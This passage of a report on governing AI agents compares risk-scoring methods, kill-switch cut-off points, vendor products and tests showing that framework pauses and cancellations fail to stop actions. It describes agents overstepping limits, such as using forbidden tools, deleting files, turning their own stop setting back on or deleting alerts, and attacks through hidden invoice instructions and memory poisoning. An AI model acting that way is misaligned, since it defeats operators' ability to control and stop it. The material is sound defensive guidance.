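OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor under the risk, but strong mitigation lowers this flaw's score from 8.7 to 6.4. The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, and strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7. An assessor who accepts a protection as strong therefore rules out High and Critical ratings, however bad the flaw is. Anyone auditing an AIVSS score should check the mitigation rating first and ask who tested the protection.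 OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their protections work.

### When half a point changes the verdict

The factors matter much more for a flaw with a low base score, because the gap to 10 is wider. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS base score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the AIVSS score is 7.1, which is High. Lowering one factor by half a point would bring the score down to 6.7, which is Medium, and lowering two by half a point each would bring it to 6.3.

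The self-modification rating in that example is open to dispute. OWASP sets it at 1.0 because the assistant updates its own goal during the conversation, but OWASP's rubric limits 1.0 to agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or can generate or run code. An assessor who followed the rubric strictly would choose a lower rating, which would reduce the flaw's severity to Medium.

The formula also pushes mild flaws up the scale. For any flaw with a factor sum of 6.5 and the default settings, it simplifies to:

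AIVSS = 6.3 + 0.37 × CVSS base score

Under these settings, a flaw that does almost no harm still scores about 6.3. If every flaw in an agent has the same factor sum, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS, but with smaller gaps between the scores. The order can change when the factor sums differ, which will mostly happen when a company compares flaws in different agents.

When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent, such as by shortening its memory or limiting its tools, because fixing the technical flaw alone would hardly lower the score. The advice is sensible when the agent's authority is the main danger, but a fix's small effect on the score is a poor reason for it, because the formula gives even a mild flaw a high score in any powerful agent. A company that can easily fix the flaw should still do so.

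### The objection to arithmetic on ordinal ratings

AIVSS ratings are ordinal, as OWASP's document acknowledges. They rank cases without measuring how far apart they are. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same increase in harm or financial loss as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average the scores of several flaws, and to treat scores within one band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent.

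Averaging an agent's flaw scores can hide a severe flaw. An agent with one flaw at 10.0 and another at 4.0 has the same average as an agent with two flaws at 7.0, but only the first has an emergency.

OWASP applies its caveat to finished scores, but the same problem affects the ten ratings that go into them. The rubric establishes only that "partial" lies between "none" and "full", so the value of 0.5 is a convention. If OWASP had chosen 0.2 instead, the ratings would still be in the right order, but the assistant with the altered goal would score 6.9 rather than 7.1 and move from High to Medium, even if assessors judged it the same way. Adding the factors also gives them equal weight, so the power to act without approval counts the same as the ability to remember past sessions.

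A difference as small as the one between 6.8 and 7.2 may come from the choice of 0.5, so it is hard to accept OWASP's view that this difference is meaningful because it crosses a boundary between bands.

Despite this objection, the scores can still sort flaws roughly. The retained administrator's credential scores 9.5 when "partial" counts as 0.5 and 9.3 when it counts as 0.2, and it stays Critical when two factors change by half a point. A company can reasonably fix that flaw before one that scores 5.0. If a flaw scores near the boundary between two bands, the company should recalculate with the disputed ratings changed and use the higher band if the two results fall in different bands.

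The list of factors is also useful without the total, because it shows which features of the agent make the flaw worse and therefore what the company could restrict. OWASP's team is working on a companion method in which assessors follow a decision tree to a recommended response, so that the response would depend less on small differences in the score.

### AgentRiskBOM and the missing emergency stop

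A company often has to judge an agent before anyone has found a specific flaw in it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a bill of materials for this purpose. An ordinary software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. Theirs records what an agent can do, including its tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. A simple program then calculates a score out of 100 from six inputs:

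- how much the agent does without a person
- the risk tier of its most dangerous tool
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to the outside world
- how long its memory lasts
- weaknesses in how the company governs it

A missing emergency stop raises the last of these, as do missing logs, overbroad credentials, uncontrolled changes to prompts, and high-risk tools that an agent can use without approval. AgentRiskBOM therefore accounts for an emergency stop, which NeuralTrust's controls leave out. But the paper does not give the weights, so a reader can't work out how many points a missing stop adds.

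Dutta and Moharir tested the method on 13 open-source agents, which scored 53.5 on average. AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent, scored highest at 71.0 because it had considerable autonomy, powerful tools and access to internal data. Seven of the agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, which the researchers treat as a reason for closer review.

They then scored the same agents with a second formula that used different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the formulas gave the same label, such as Moderate or High, to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The ranking is therefore more dependable than the label. Even the agreement on ranking is limited evidence, because the same team created both formulas and compared neither with actual harm.

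The comparison between versions may be the most practical part for a company that already uses an agent. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their program detected all 33 and identified the type of each. If a developer gave the records sub-agent permission to release payments and updated its record, a reviewer would see the change before the new version went live.

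The program can compare only written records, so it would find no difference if the developer added the permission without updating the record. Similarly, an agent can get a better score because its owner declares an emergency stop, even if the stop has never worked. A company that adopts the method could fix this second problem by adding fields for the date of the last shutdown test and how long the agent took to halt, and by counting a stop as missing if those fields are not filled in.

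Dutta and Moharir themselves recommend using the score to decide which agents need attention first, and they reject its use as a safety certificate.

### TrustX ARC and its twelve dimensions

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers to help a company decide how much scrutiny an agent needs before it goes into use. An assessor rates the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The published example is a typical autonomous agent, such as one that resolves customer requests on its own.

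| Dimension | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Independent actions | Chains of actions | Continuous feedback loops | 3 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 2 |
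| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Outside or cross-domain systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A department | The enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 3 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or harm that spreads | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 2 |
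| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or highly valuable | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Restricted outputs | Several controlled outputs | External or multi-tool routes | 2 |

The ratings add up to 28, an average of 2.33, and the agent is in Tier 3, the highest, but the tier doesn't depend on the average. An agent is placed in Tier 3 if it has a single rating of 3 or if it is fully autonomous, which is the top level of a separate five-level scale and means a person can only watch. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that several low ratings could not hide one serious danger.

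The average is supposed to help separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but under the published rules it never does. An agent belongs in Tier 1 only if every rating is 1, so its average is also 1. If any rating is 2 and none is 3, the agent is in Tier 2 whatever its average. Apart from the autonomy scale, the tier is the highest rating on any dimension.

Much of the objection to AIVSS doesn't apply to ARC, because ARC uses the highest rating, and finding it doesn't require knowing how far apart 1, 2 and 3 are. The assessor still has to accept that a 3 for long-term memory deserves the same tier as a 3 for irreversible actions, which is debatable.

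The accounts-payable agent gets a 3 for action authority because it releases payments, and a 3 for reversibility because it can't recall them. These two ratings put it in Tier 3 regardless of the other ten.

Liu and colleagues reach a different result for their own example of a transaction agent. Their example carries out purchases and payments, yet they rate its action authority at 1, the rating for agents that only read or advise. The ratings total 15 and average 1.25, which places the example in Tier 2. In their rubric, full authority to execute transactions rates a 3, and correcting that one rating would move the example to Tier 3. They say their ratings illustrate typical agents rather than specific systems and acknowledge that people may interpret the rubric differently. A company should therefore rate its own agent rather than rely on the tier suggested for its type.

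The rule's drawback is that it puts many agents in Tier 3. Four of the seven published examples are there, and none is in Tier 1. Liu and colleagues consider whether this would discourage useful but risky products, and argue that early warnings give developers time to build protections. That may be true, but a company with most of its agents in Tier 3 would still need another way to decide which to examine first. It could use the total of each agent's ratings as a rough guide, though this has the same weakness as any sum of ordinal ratings.

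ARC recommends protections based on the tier. For Tier 1, it recommends documentation and logs. Tier 2 adds kill switches and closer monitoring, and Tier 3 adds measures such as outside validation and possibly board approval. Having a kill switch does not lower the tier. ARC also has a checklist of basic agent properties, which includes a defined stopping condition. This is the point at which the agent ends its own task, such as after the last invoice, and it does not affect the tier.

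### Comparing the agent with the company's governance

None of these ratings shows whether the company can supervise the agent. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* contains a maturity model that addresses this question. OWASP published the model on 3 June and presented it the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026).

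The model has six categories of deployment. AT0 is shadow AI, AT1 is an assistant built into a vendor's product, and AT2 is an AI platform that connects to the company's data but can't run arbitrary code. AT3 covers agents that employees assemble with low-code tools, AT4 covers agents that write and run code, and AT5 covers custom agents that a company builds itself. The accounts-payable agent in the running example is AT5 if the company built it.

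The assessor then compares the category with the company's level of governance.

| Governance level | What the company has | What it might mean in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Unaware | Informal oversight and little logging | Nobody in security knows that an agent pays suppliers |
| 1: Experimentation | General AI policies, but no defined limits on autonomy | The finance team runs the agent without a payment limit |
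| 2: Policy-defined | Named owners, logs and human decisions on high-impact actions | A manager approves large payments |
| 3: Continuous oversight | Real-time monitoring, automatically enforced policies and kill switches | Security staff can pause the agent while it works |

Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who co-led the report, presented the combinations as a coloured table. Green means governance matches the deployment, and yellow means the security team may not see everything. Red means governance is too weak, and Fogel advised against operating in those cells.

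The categories can overlap. If a finance analyst builds an agent with a low-code tool and tells nobody, the agent is AT0 because nobody approved it and AT3 because she used a low-code tool. The company would do better to record both, since approval would remove the AT0 label without changing what the agent can do.

Kill switches first appear in the model at Level 3, where they let the company pause an agent's autonomy. At Level 2, people make the high-impact decisions, so a company might manage without a switch if someone actually approves every payment. Nobody does in the accounts-payable example, so its operator needs a way to stop the agent now, even if real-time dashboards and automatically enforced policies are years away. ARC's recommendation of a kill switch from Tier 2 upwards is the better guide for such an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's description of Level 3 mentions no time limit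 or test for the switch, so reaching that level would not by itself show kill-switch readiness.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on the decision that the company has to make.

| Decision | Method | What it rates | Where a stop control enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaw to fix first | AIVSS | One flaw in an agent | As a possible mitigation, if someone has validated it |
| Whether a new version needs review | AgentRiskBOM | One version of an agent | A missing emergency stop raises the score |
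| How much scrutiny a planned use needs | TrustX ARC | An agent in a particular use | Recommended from Tier 2 upwards |
| Whether the company can govern this type of agent | OWASP maturity model | The match between deployment and governance | Expected at governance Level 3 |

A company with little time should probably begin with ARC. It needs only twelve ratings and no special software, and the highest rating shows what is most worrying about the agent. The company can then keep an inventory in the style of AgentRiskBOM and compare it from one release to the next. AIVSS becomes useful once red teaming or an incident has revealed specific flaws to rank. The maturity model is more useful for planning, because it can show managers whether the company is building agents faster than it is learning to supervise them.

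Whichever method the company uses, two people should rate the agent separately before they compare answers. If one gives the payments sub-agent a 2 for reversibility and the other a 3, they may disagree about whether the bank can recall a payment. Settling that question is more useful than averaging their ratings. The company should also repeat the assessment whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential, because all of these methods describe the agent as it was on the day of the assessment.

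### Why a good score does not show that an agent can be stopped

Two hypothetical copies of the accounts-payable agent have the same tools, credentials and memory, and each has an emergency stop listed in its inventory. When the operator uses the stop on the first copy, all three of its agents halt within ten seconds. On the second copy, the main agent halts but the payments sub-agent keeps working through its queue for an hour.

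ARC puts both copies in Tier 3. AgentRiskBOM gives them the same score because both declare a stop mechanism. If both retain the administrator's credential, AIVSS scores that flaw 9.5 in each. Someone has to run a shutdown test and watch the payment system to see the difference between them.

An assessor can also make an agent look safer by assuming that its kill switch works. In ARC, the choice between a 2 and a 3 for autonomy depends partly on whether a person can intervene while the agent is running. In AIVSS, counting an untested kill switch as strong mitigation can lower a flaw's rating from Critical to Medium, although OWASP's rules forbid this.

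## Choosing where to cut an agent off

If a stop command halts the main agent but misses the payments sub-agent, the operator has cut the agents off in the wrong place. Operators can cut agents off at the framework, a gateway, the host process or the network, or by revoking their credentials or blocking their access to a model. Each method leaves something running, and most can disturb other software. The operator needs to choose before an incident, because several methods work only if prepared in advance.

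### What each cut leaves running

Stopping the agent's loop in its framework usually causes the least disruption. Other agents keep running, but the agent's own sub-agents may too. This method suits ordinary mistakes, such as matching invoices to the wrong purchase orders. It is a poor choice if the framework has hung or an attacker controls it. Frameworks also differ in whether their pause and cancel commands prevent further actions.

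A gateway blocks the agent's requests while the agent keeps running. The agent may then look for another route to the same result, and the gateway can't block traffic that doesn't pass through it. A gateway is a good place to cut the agent off first when one kind of effect matters most. OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which for a payment means the payment system or a gateway directly in front of it.

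MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how to block one agent at a gateway. The customer first has to register each agent under a unique ID, arrange for that ID to appear in the agent's tokens, and apply the kill-switch policy to every model proxy (the type of gateway agents use to call a model). An administrator can then quarantine an agent and restore it later. The policy blocks only exact ID matches, so if a payments sub-agent has its own ID, quarantining the main agent doesn't affect it. The policy also blocks only calls to the model, so a payment the model has already requested can still go ahead.

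Revoking an agent's credentials removes its authority even when nobody knows where it is running. The agent's loop continues, but its requests start to fail. With Okta's kill switch, an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. If they last an hour, the three accounts-payable agents could make up to 1,200 more tool calls. Any other software that shares the credential or the authorization server also loses access. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity, which avoids some of this damage.

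Terminating the host process works even if the framework's stop command fails. But it erases the process's memory, including evidence of what went wrong, and a scheduler may restart the program. Sub-agents on other machines also keep running. Axios similarly reports that switching off individual servers may not stop powerful AI systems, because they run across several computers.

Network isolation leaves the program and its memory intact for investigators. The agent can still change files on its own machine, and payments already in the payment system's queue will go out on schedule. Everything else on the machine also loses its connection. Isolation is the right choice when data may be leaving the company or an attacker may have taken over the machine. The security team should keep a separate management connection, or it will cut itself off too.

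Blocking an agent's model access is a good way to stop runaway usage costs, but it fails if the framework can switch to another model. It also doesn't stop tool calls the model has already requested or scheduled jobs the agent has created, because neither needs the model. If several agents share a model key, blocking that key stops them all.

| Cut-off point | What the command does | What can keep running | Who else it can affect | When to choose it |
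|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Ends the loop | Sent requests, separate sub-agents | Usually nobody | An ordinary mistake by a working agent |
| Gateway | Refuses requests | The loop, traffic by other routes | Everyone on a shared route, if the block is broad | One dangerous type of action |
| Credentials | Withdraws authority | The loop, tokens nobody has revoked | Software that shares the credential | A leaked key or an agent nobody can locate |
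| Host process | Ends the program | Copies and sub-agents elsewhere | Other work in the same process | A framework that does not respond |
| Network | Isolates the machine | Local work, queued payments | Everything on the machine | Suspected data theft or takeover |
| Model access | Blocks calls to the model | Requested tool calls, scheduled jobs | Agents that share the model key | Runaway model use |

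### Combining cuts in accounts payable

Suppose an employee notices that the payments sub-agent is sending money to an account that the supplier doesn't recognise. No single cut deals with the whole problem, so the operator might act in this order:

1. Refuse all payments from the agents at the payment gateway.
2. Revoke the credentials of all three agents.
3. End all three loops and disable the schedule that starts them.
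4. Search the payment system for queued payments and cancel them where possible.

The operator closes the gateway first because that stops the loss whichever agent is at fault. If the operator began by stopping the main agent's loop, the payments sub-agent could keep paying while staff looked for its credentials. Staff still need to revoke credentials after the gateway has closed, because the records sub-agent can edit bank details and the main agent can send emails.

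A company can also use one button to make several cuts. The hard stop described in TechTarget ends network connections and container runtimes and revokes the agent's access and keys. This saves time but is disruptive. Responders still need to see whether each part worked, because a single success message could hide a token that the system failed to revoke.

### What the commercial switches do

CrowdStrike introduced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. An administrator can stop an agent at the company's gateway, prevent it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the corporate network. CrowdStrike also advertises the ability to terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs", but at launch this was still due "soon" for endpoints, the laptops and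 servers that agents run on.

Customers therefore have to check which of their agents the gateway covers. menow.fr's *CrowdStrike ajoute un bouton d’arrêt pour les agents IA* lists Claude Code, Codex, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several other products among the integrations. A company that built its own accounts-payable agent can't assume that its payment traffic passes through the same gateway. As the article notes, the launch also doesn't independently demonstrate that the switch works.

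Straiker launched its kill switch in August. Shah (2026) says in *The Agentic Kill Switch* that it can revoke an agent's tools, freeze its memory, suspend its session or halt a whole fleet. Freezing memory could help after a memory-poisoning attack, since investigators could inspect a planted entry, such as a false note about a supplier, before anything overwrites it. Mitchell (2026) says in *Straiker launches kill switch for enterprise AI agents* that the product supports coding agents and agent-building platforms.

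Shah, Straiker's head of product, says the switch takes an agent offline in seconds, but he gives no measured halt time. He reports a 98.1% true-positive rate for the company's detection models but not their false-alarm rate, which a customer would need to know before letting the models stop agents automatically.

JetStream Security's product maps each agent's access rights to a responsible owner and stops an agent by revoking its rights. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports the company's claim that the action is reversible and leaves other agents running. Stopping only the intended agent depends on each agent having its own rights. If the payments sub-agent shares an account with the company's payroll software, revoking the account's access will stop both.

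| Product | Available, according to the vendor | Missing or still to come | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Gateway stop, relaunch block, network cut | Termination on endpoints, planned at launch | Administrator |
| Straiker Agentic Kill Switch | Tool revocation, memory freeze, session suspension, fleet stop | A measured halt time | Security team |
| JetStream AI Kill Switch | Reversible revocation of one agent's rights | An independent test of its precision | A person, on demand |
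| Okta for AI Agents | Manual block on new tokens | Automatic triggers, on the roadmap in June 2026 | Administrator |

At the accounts-payable company, Okta's switch could block new logins and CrowdStrike's could keep the program from restarting, but neither shows what the payment system has already accepted. The operator has to check the payment system before telling anyone that the agent has stopped.

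### Responses short of a full stop

Many problems don't justify stopping an agent. The operator can choose among six responses, from refusing one action to stopping every agent in the company. "One agent" here means the main accounts-payable agent and its two sub-agents.

| Response | In accounts payable | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Deny one action | The payment system refuses a payment to an account changed that day | All other work, including another attempt |
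| Remove one tool | The payments sub-agent loses access to the payment system | Emails and edits to supplier records |
| Make access read-only | The agents can't pay, edit records or send emails | Reading invoices and matching them with purchase orders |
| Pause | All three loops wait, with their progress saved | Payments already sent |
| Stop one agent | The operator ends all three loops and revokes their credentials | The company's other agents |
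| Stop the fleet | The operator stops every agent | Conventional software and manual work |

Read-only access has to block outgoing messages as well as database changes. An agent that can't edit any records can still disclose bank details if it can read them and send emails.

The responder should choose the mildest response that covers everything the fault could cause. A duplicate invoice calls for refusing one payment. If hidden text in an invoice has caused the records sub-agent to change bank details, the responder should make all three agents read-only, because the same text may affect a later payment or email. A stolen credential calls for stopping the agent. A fleet stop makes sense if a poisoned invoice-reading add-on has reached many agents and nobody knows which ones.

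A responder can start anywhere on the list. If money is already leaving the company, removing the payment tool at once is safer than refusing suspicious payments one by one. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority and then checking that downstream work is contained. The check matters because the narrowest cut is the most likely to miss something.

Cerbos' *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch* argues for reducing an agent's access gradually. In a bank or payments network, an instant stop can cause a new incident, such as suppliers going unpaid or a batch being only half sent. Cerbos has a commercial interest in finer control over access, but the concern is reasonable. However, gradual reduction is dangerous when an attacker controls the agent, because every step that leaves some access gives the attacker more time.

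After any of these responses, the company has to repair what the agent changed. *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, recommends being able to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop it, and keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach. If an agent changed a supplier's bank details, a backup would restore the old ones but would not recover money already sent to the new account.

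### Human and automatic triggers

An automatic rule can stop an agent within one tool call, which is faster than a person can respond. However, it can raise false alarms where a person would not, such as when a burst of payments is only the normal month-end run. An outsider who discovered which phrases in an invoice trigger the rule could also halt the company's payments by emailing an invoice that contains them.

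Vendors and advisers disagree about whether automatic or manual shutdown should come first. MuleSoft's software flags suspicious agents but doesn't quarantine them until a person has reviewed the evidence, and CrowdStrike's switch also requires an administrator to act. The Berkeley Agentic AI Profile, a set of risk-management recommendations, calls for automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a switch in Trust3 AI's Agent DOS product that can stop a running agent automatically or on a person's command, but Trust3 AI's press release left open whether a low security score would stop one.

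OpenAI would limit automatic responses to clearly bounded containment actions that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. The payment hold described earlier fits this division because a rule imposes the hold and a person decides whether to stop the agent. If that person took 15 minutes, the agents might make 300 more tool calls, but none could release money. A false alarm would delay payments by 15 minutes.

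The company also needs to decide who may stop an agent. One trained person on duty should be able to do so without calling a meeting, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to correct than a fraudulent payment. Restarting an agent deserves more care, so a second person could first confirm that someone has fixed the cause and reviewed any saved instructions.

### Knowing which agent to stop

Parnes' objection is about both finding the right agent in time and "proving afterward what it did", as he told Cybernews. Both are difficult in the bank-details fraud. An alarm from the payment system points to the payments sub-agent, but the hidden instruction may still be in the main agent's memory.

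IT leaders can be confident that they would find a rogue agent but doubt that they could quickly measure its impact. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a WanAware survey in which about 90% of the IT leaders who responded expected to be able to find such an agent, while just 26% expected to know its impact within minutes. These are self-assessments collected by a company that sells monitoring, so they don't show how well anyone would do in practice.

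Parnes is right that identifying the responsible agent is often harder than issuing the stop command, but choosing the right cut-off point can make this less difficult. A payment gateway can hold every payment from the accounts-payable system before anyone knows which agent is to blame, whereas revoking one agent's credentials requires knowing that first. If the company gives each agent its own identity and logs which agent requested each action, investigators can trace the fraud back to the invoice while the payments are on hold.

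### Redirecting an agent instead of stopping it

The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort and that guiding an agent back to its task is usually better. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the company distinguishes hijacked agents from overeager ones. If an attacker has taken control, Check Point says an automatic system should stop the agent immediately, since people can't react quickly enough. It considers overeager agents much more common. When these agents meet an obstacle, they use a forbidden tool or delete files to finish their task.

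Stopping an overeager agent also stops its useful work. Check Point warns that users may eventually try to get around security controls that interrupt them too readily. Its alternative, agentic steering, compares each planned action with the original task. It allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to suggest a safe way forward.

Check Point compared offering agents a safe alternative to dangerous actions with blocking those actions and with having no security mechanism. Offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and the agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without protection. ETN gives no figures, so the size of the drop in task completion is unknown. The experiment took place in a research environment and did not test a commercial product.

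Check Point recommends redirection mainly for overeager agents, but the reported safety result concerns attacks. It doesn't show how often redirection would stop an overeager agent from deleting the wrong files. Check Point also has a commercial interest in what companies choose, because it sells runtime controls for agents, which Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane* (2026) describes.

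Academic work gives the idea some independent support. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) record an agent's activity in database tables, track where each piece of data came from and check its movement against written policies. When the agent breaks a policy, it receives feedback specific to that situation. On AgentDyn, a test of agents under attack, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed more tasks than with no defence.

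In accounts payable, such a policy could forbid payments to any account number that came from an invoice. If the agent tried to make one, the software would refuse it and tell the agent to use the number already in the supplier record. This would protect the company from a false number in an invoice, but not from one that an attacker had already put in the supplier record, unless someone had written a policy for that too. A 0% attack rate on one benchmark doesn't mean a company's own policies have no gaps.

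*RAIL Guard* (2026) reports more modest results. Guardrail feedback reduced unsafe tool use from 10.6% to 7.1%, while agents completed between 34% and 38% of their tasks. In 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after feedback, it never switched to a different unsafe tool call. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If agents made such a switch 5% of the time, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none in 31 cases.

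*ToolSafe* (2026) also replaces termination with feedback, which the agent receives before each tool call runs. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) adds a requirement that, after a warning, the agent either refuse the task or propose a new action for the guardrail to check. Without that second check, the records sub-agent could respond to a warning by making the same change through another tool.

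Redirection is worth using for ordinary errors, as long as the software blocks the unsafe action whether or not the agent follows the advice. The operator should also limit the number of attempts. If the payments sub-agent proposes three forbidden payments in a row, it may be under an attacker's control, and each explanation of a refusal may help the attacker find a gap in the rules. At that point the system should pause the agent and call a person.

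### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

Redirection and stopping both fail if the agent can alter the control. An instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out. The security company Cogent argues for applying fixed rules at each tool call, using a mechanism that the model "cannot read, edit, or argue with". Cogent's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* concedes that an agent may still find a route that the rules don't cover.

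An agent may interfere with its kill switch to finish a task, even if it has no desire to survive. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has to pay every approved invoice by five o'clock, and the stop setting is in a database that it can edit. When a payment fails, the agent may find the setting, treat it as a configuration error and turn payments back on. The operator can prevent this by keeping the setting in a separate system and giving the agent no permission to change it.

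The same separation should apply to everything the stop relies on. The agent's account shouldn't be able to edit gateway rules, issue new credentials or restart the host process. Security alerts shouldn't go only to the invoice mailbox, where the main agent could file or delete them before anyone reads them.

A stop control must also keep working when the service running the agent fails. If the only stop button is on the agent framework's dashboard and the framework crashes, the operator may lose the button while a sub-agent on another server keeps making payments. The same problem can arise when a provider hosts both the agent and its controls, unless the company has its own payment gateway.

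The company then has to decide what happens if the stop control is unavailable. A control fails open if the agent can carry on without it, and fails closed if the agent has to stop. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends failing closed. A payment gateway that fails closed refuses to release money whenever it can't check whether someone has pressed stop, so a brief outage of the control can hold up every supplier's payment. The company can accept that risk for payments and still let the agent look up purchase orders during the outage.

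Responders also need a separate emergency login that the agent cannot access. If they sign in through the authorization server they have to disable, they may lock themselves out before they finish revoking the agent's tokens.

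## Whether pause, cancel and timeout prevent further actions

Agent frameworks offer commands to pause a run, cancel it or end it after a deadline, but an agent can still send a payment after any of them. LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, has a pause feature called an interrupt, which waits for a person's answer before the run continues. LangChain's *Interrupts* says it lets developers "pause graph execution at specific points". A manager who receives an approval request from such a system could reasonably assume that the agent is doing nothing until they answer.

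A July 2026 preprint tested this assumption on six frameworks, and each violated it in at least one way. A single researcher wrote the preprint, designed the tests and built the proposed fix, so the results need independent confirmation. The frameworks' documentation and public bug reports already support some of the results.

### Four guarantees and how to test them

The researcher started from four things that an operator expects:

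- While a run waits for approval, it causes no effects.
- A rejected action never happens.
- When a run resumes, it does not repeat an action it has already carried out.
- After a cancellation or timeout, the run causes no further effects.

All four guarantees concern an agent's effects on other systems. The agent may keep calculating after a cancellation without breaking the last one, as long as nothing it does reaches another system.

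For each guarantee, the researcher defined a violation in advance and wrote a small program that could produce it. To test the approval pause, for example, the program starts two branches at the same time. One asks for approval, and the other takes an action that leaves a log entry. If the entry appears before anyone has answered the request, the framework has failed. The programs contain no language model, so random variation in a model's output can't cause a failure. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

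The six frameworks were LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js 1.4.7, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI 1.15.1.

| Framework | Another action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resume | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a background thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
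| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a background thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a background thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a background thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before it reports the timeout |

Rejection has no column because it failed wherever the pause failed. Once the other action has happened, rejecting it changes nothing.

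The timeout results for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework are weaker evidence about the frameworks themselves, because neither had a built-in time limit for a whole run and the researcher imposed a deadline from outside. The OpenAI framework rejects a time limit on the kind of tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but better than accepting a limit that doesn't work.

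### A payment that goes out while another waits

Suppose the payments sub-agent handles two invoices from the same supplier in one step. The first is for $40,000, which needs a manager's approval, and the second is for $900, which doesn't. The framework holds the large payment and sends the manager a request. The manager sees that the bank account is wrong and rejects the payment, but by then the $900 has gone to the same account.

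In one demonstration on LangGraph, an unapproved action sent a real web request to a local test server about half a second before the program's scripted rejection. A manager who responded faster could not have stopped it, because the action finishes inside the same step that raises the approval request, before the framework returns control to any software that could deliver an answer.

The researcher tested how far the problem extends on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval point. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions in later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch.

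The last of those figures matters most to an operator. An approval placed directly before a payment held that payment, but not other work in the same step. A single approval therefore won't freeze the whole agent, and a company is much better protected if it puts an approval before every payment.

LangChain's *add human in the loop* explains that parallel branches can leave several approval requests waiting at once, and that a program can answer them together by matching each answer to its request. However, a maintainer recorded in LangGraph's public issue tracker that a step with two pending requests runs again after only one answer. The tracker still listed the general fix as an open improvement in July 2026, although the maintainers had merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs in January.

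A framework developer could fairly reply that branches are supposed to run independently, so one branch waiting a day for a manager shouldn't stop another from looking up purchase orders. The researcher accepts this and argues only that consequential actions should wait. If actions in one step can run simultaneously and an approval pauses only its own branch, there are three possibilities: the framework makes all the consequential actions in the step wait, it lets some of them happen during the pause, or something outside the step's schedule checks each action before it takes effect.

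An operator can easily get the first outcome by allowing one tool call at a time. The standard agent in τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, does this by discarding every tool call after the first in each turn. The accounts-payable agent would work more slowly, but few suppliers would notice the delay.

### A payment that repeats on resume

Suppose a developer writes a single step that sends a payment to a supplier and then asks a manager to approve closing the purchase order. When the manager approves, LangGraph resumes by running the step from the beginning, which sends the payment again.

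LangChain documents this behaviour, warning that "any code before the interrupt runs again", and its JavaScript documentation contains the same warning. The test therefore confirmed a stated design choice. Developers who assume that "resume" continues from the same line will get the duplicate, which they could avoid by reading the documentation.

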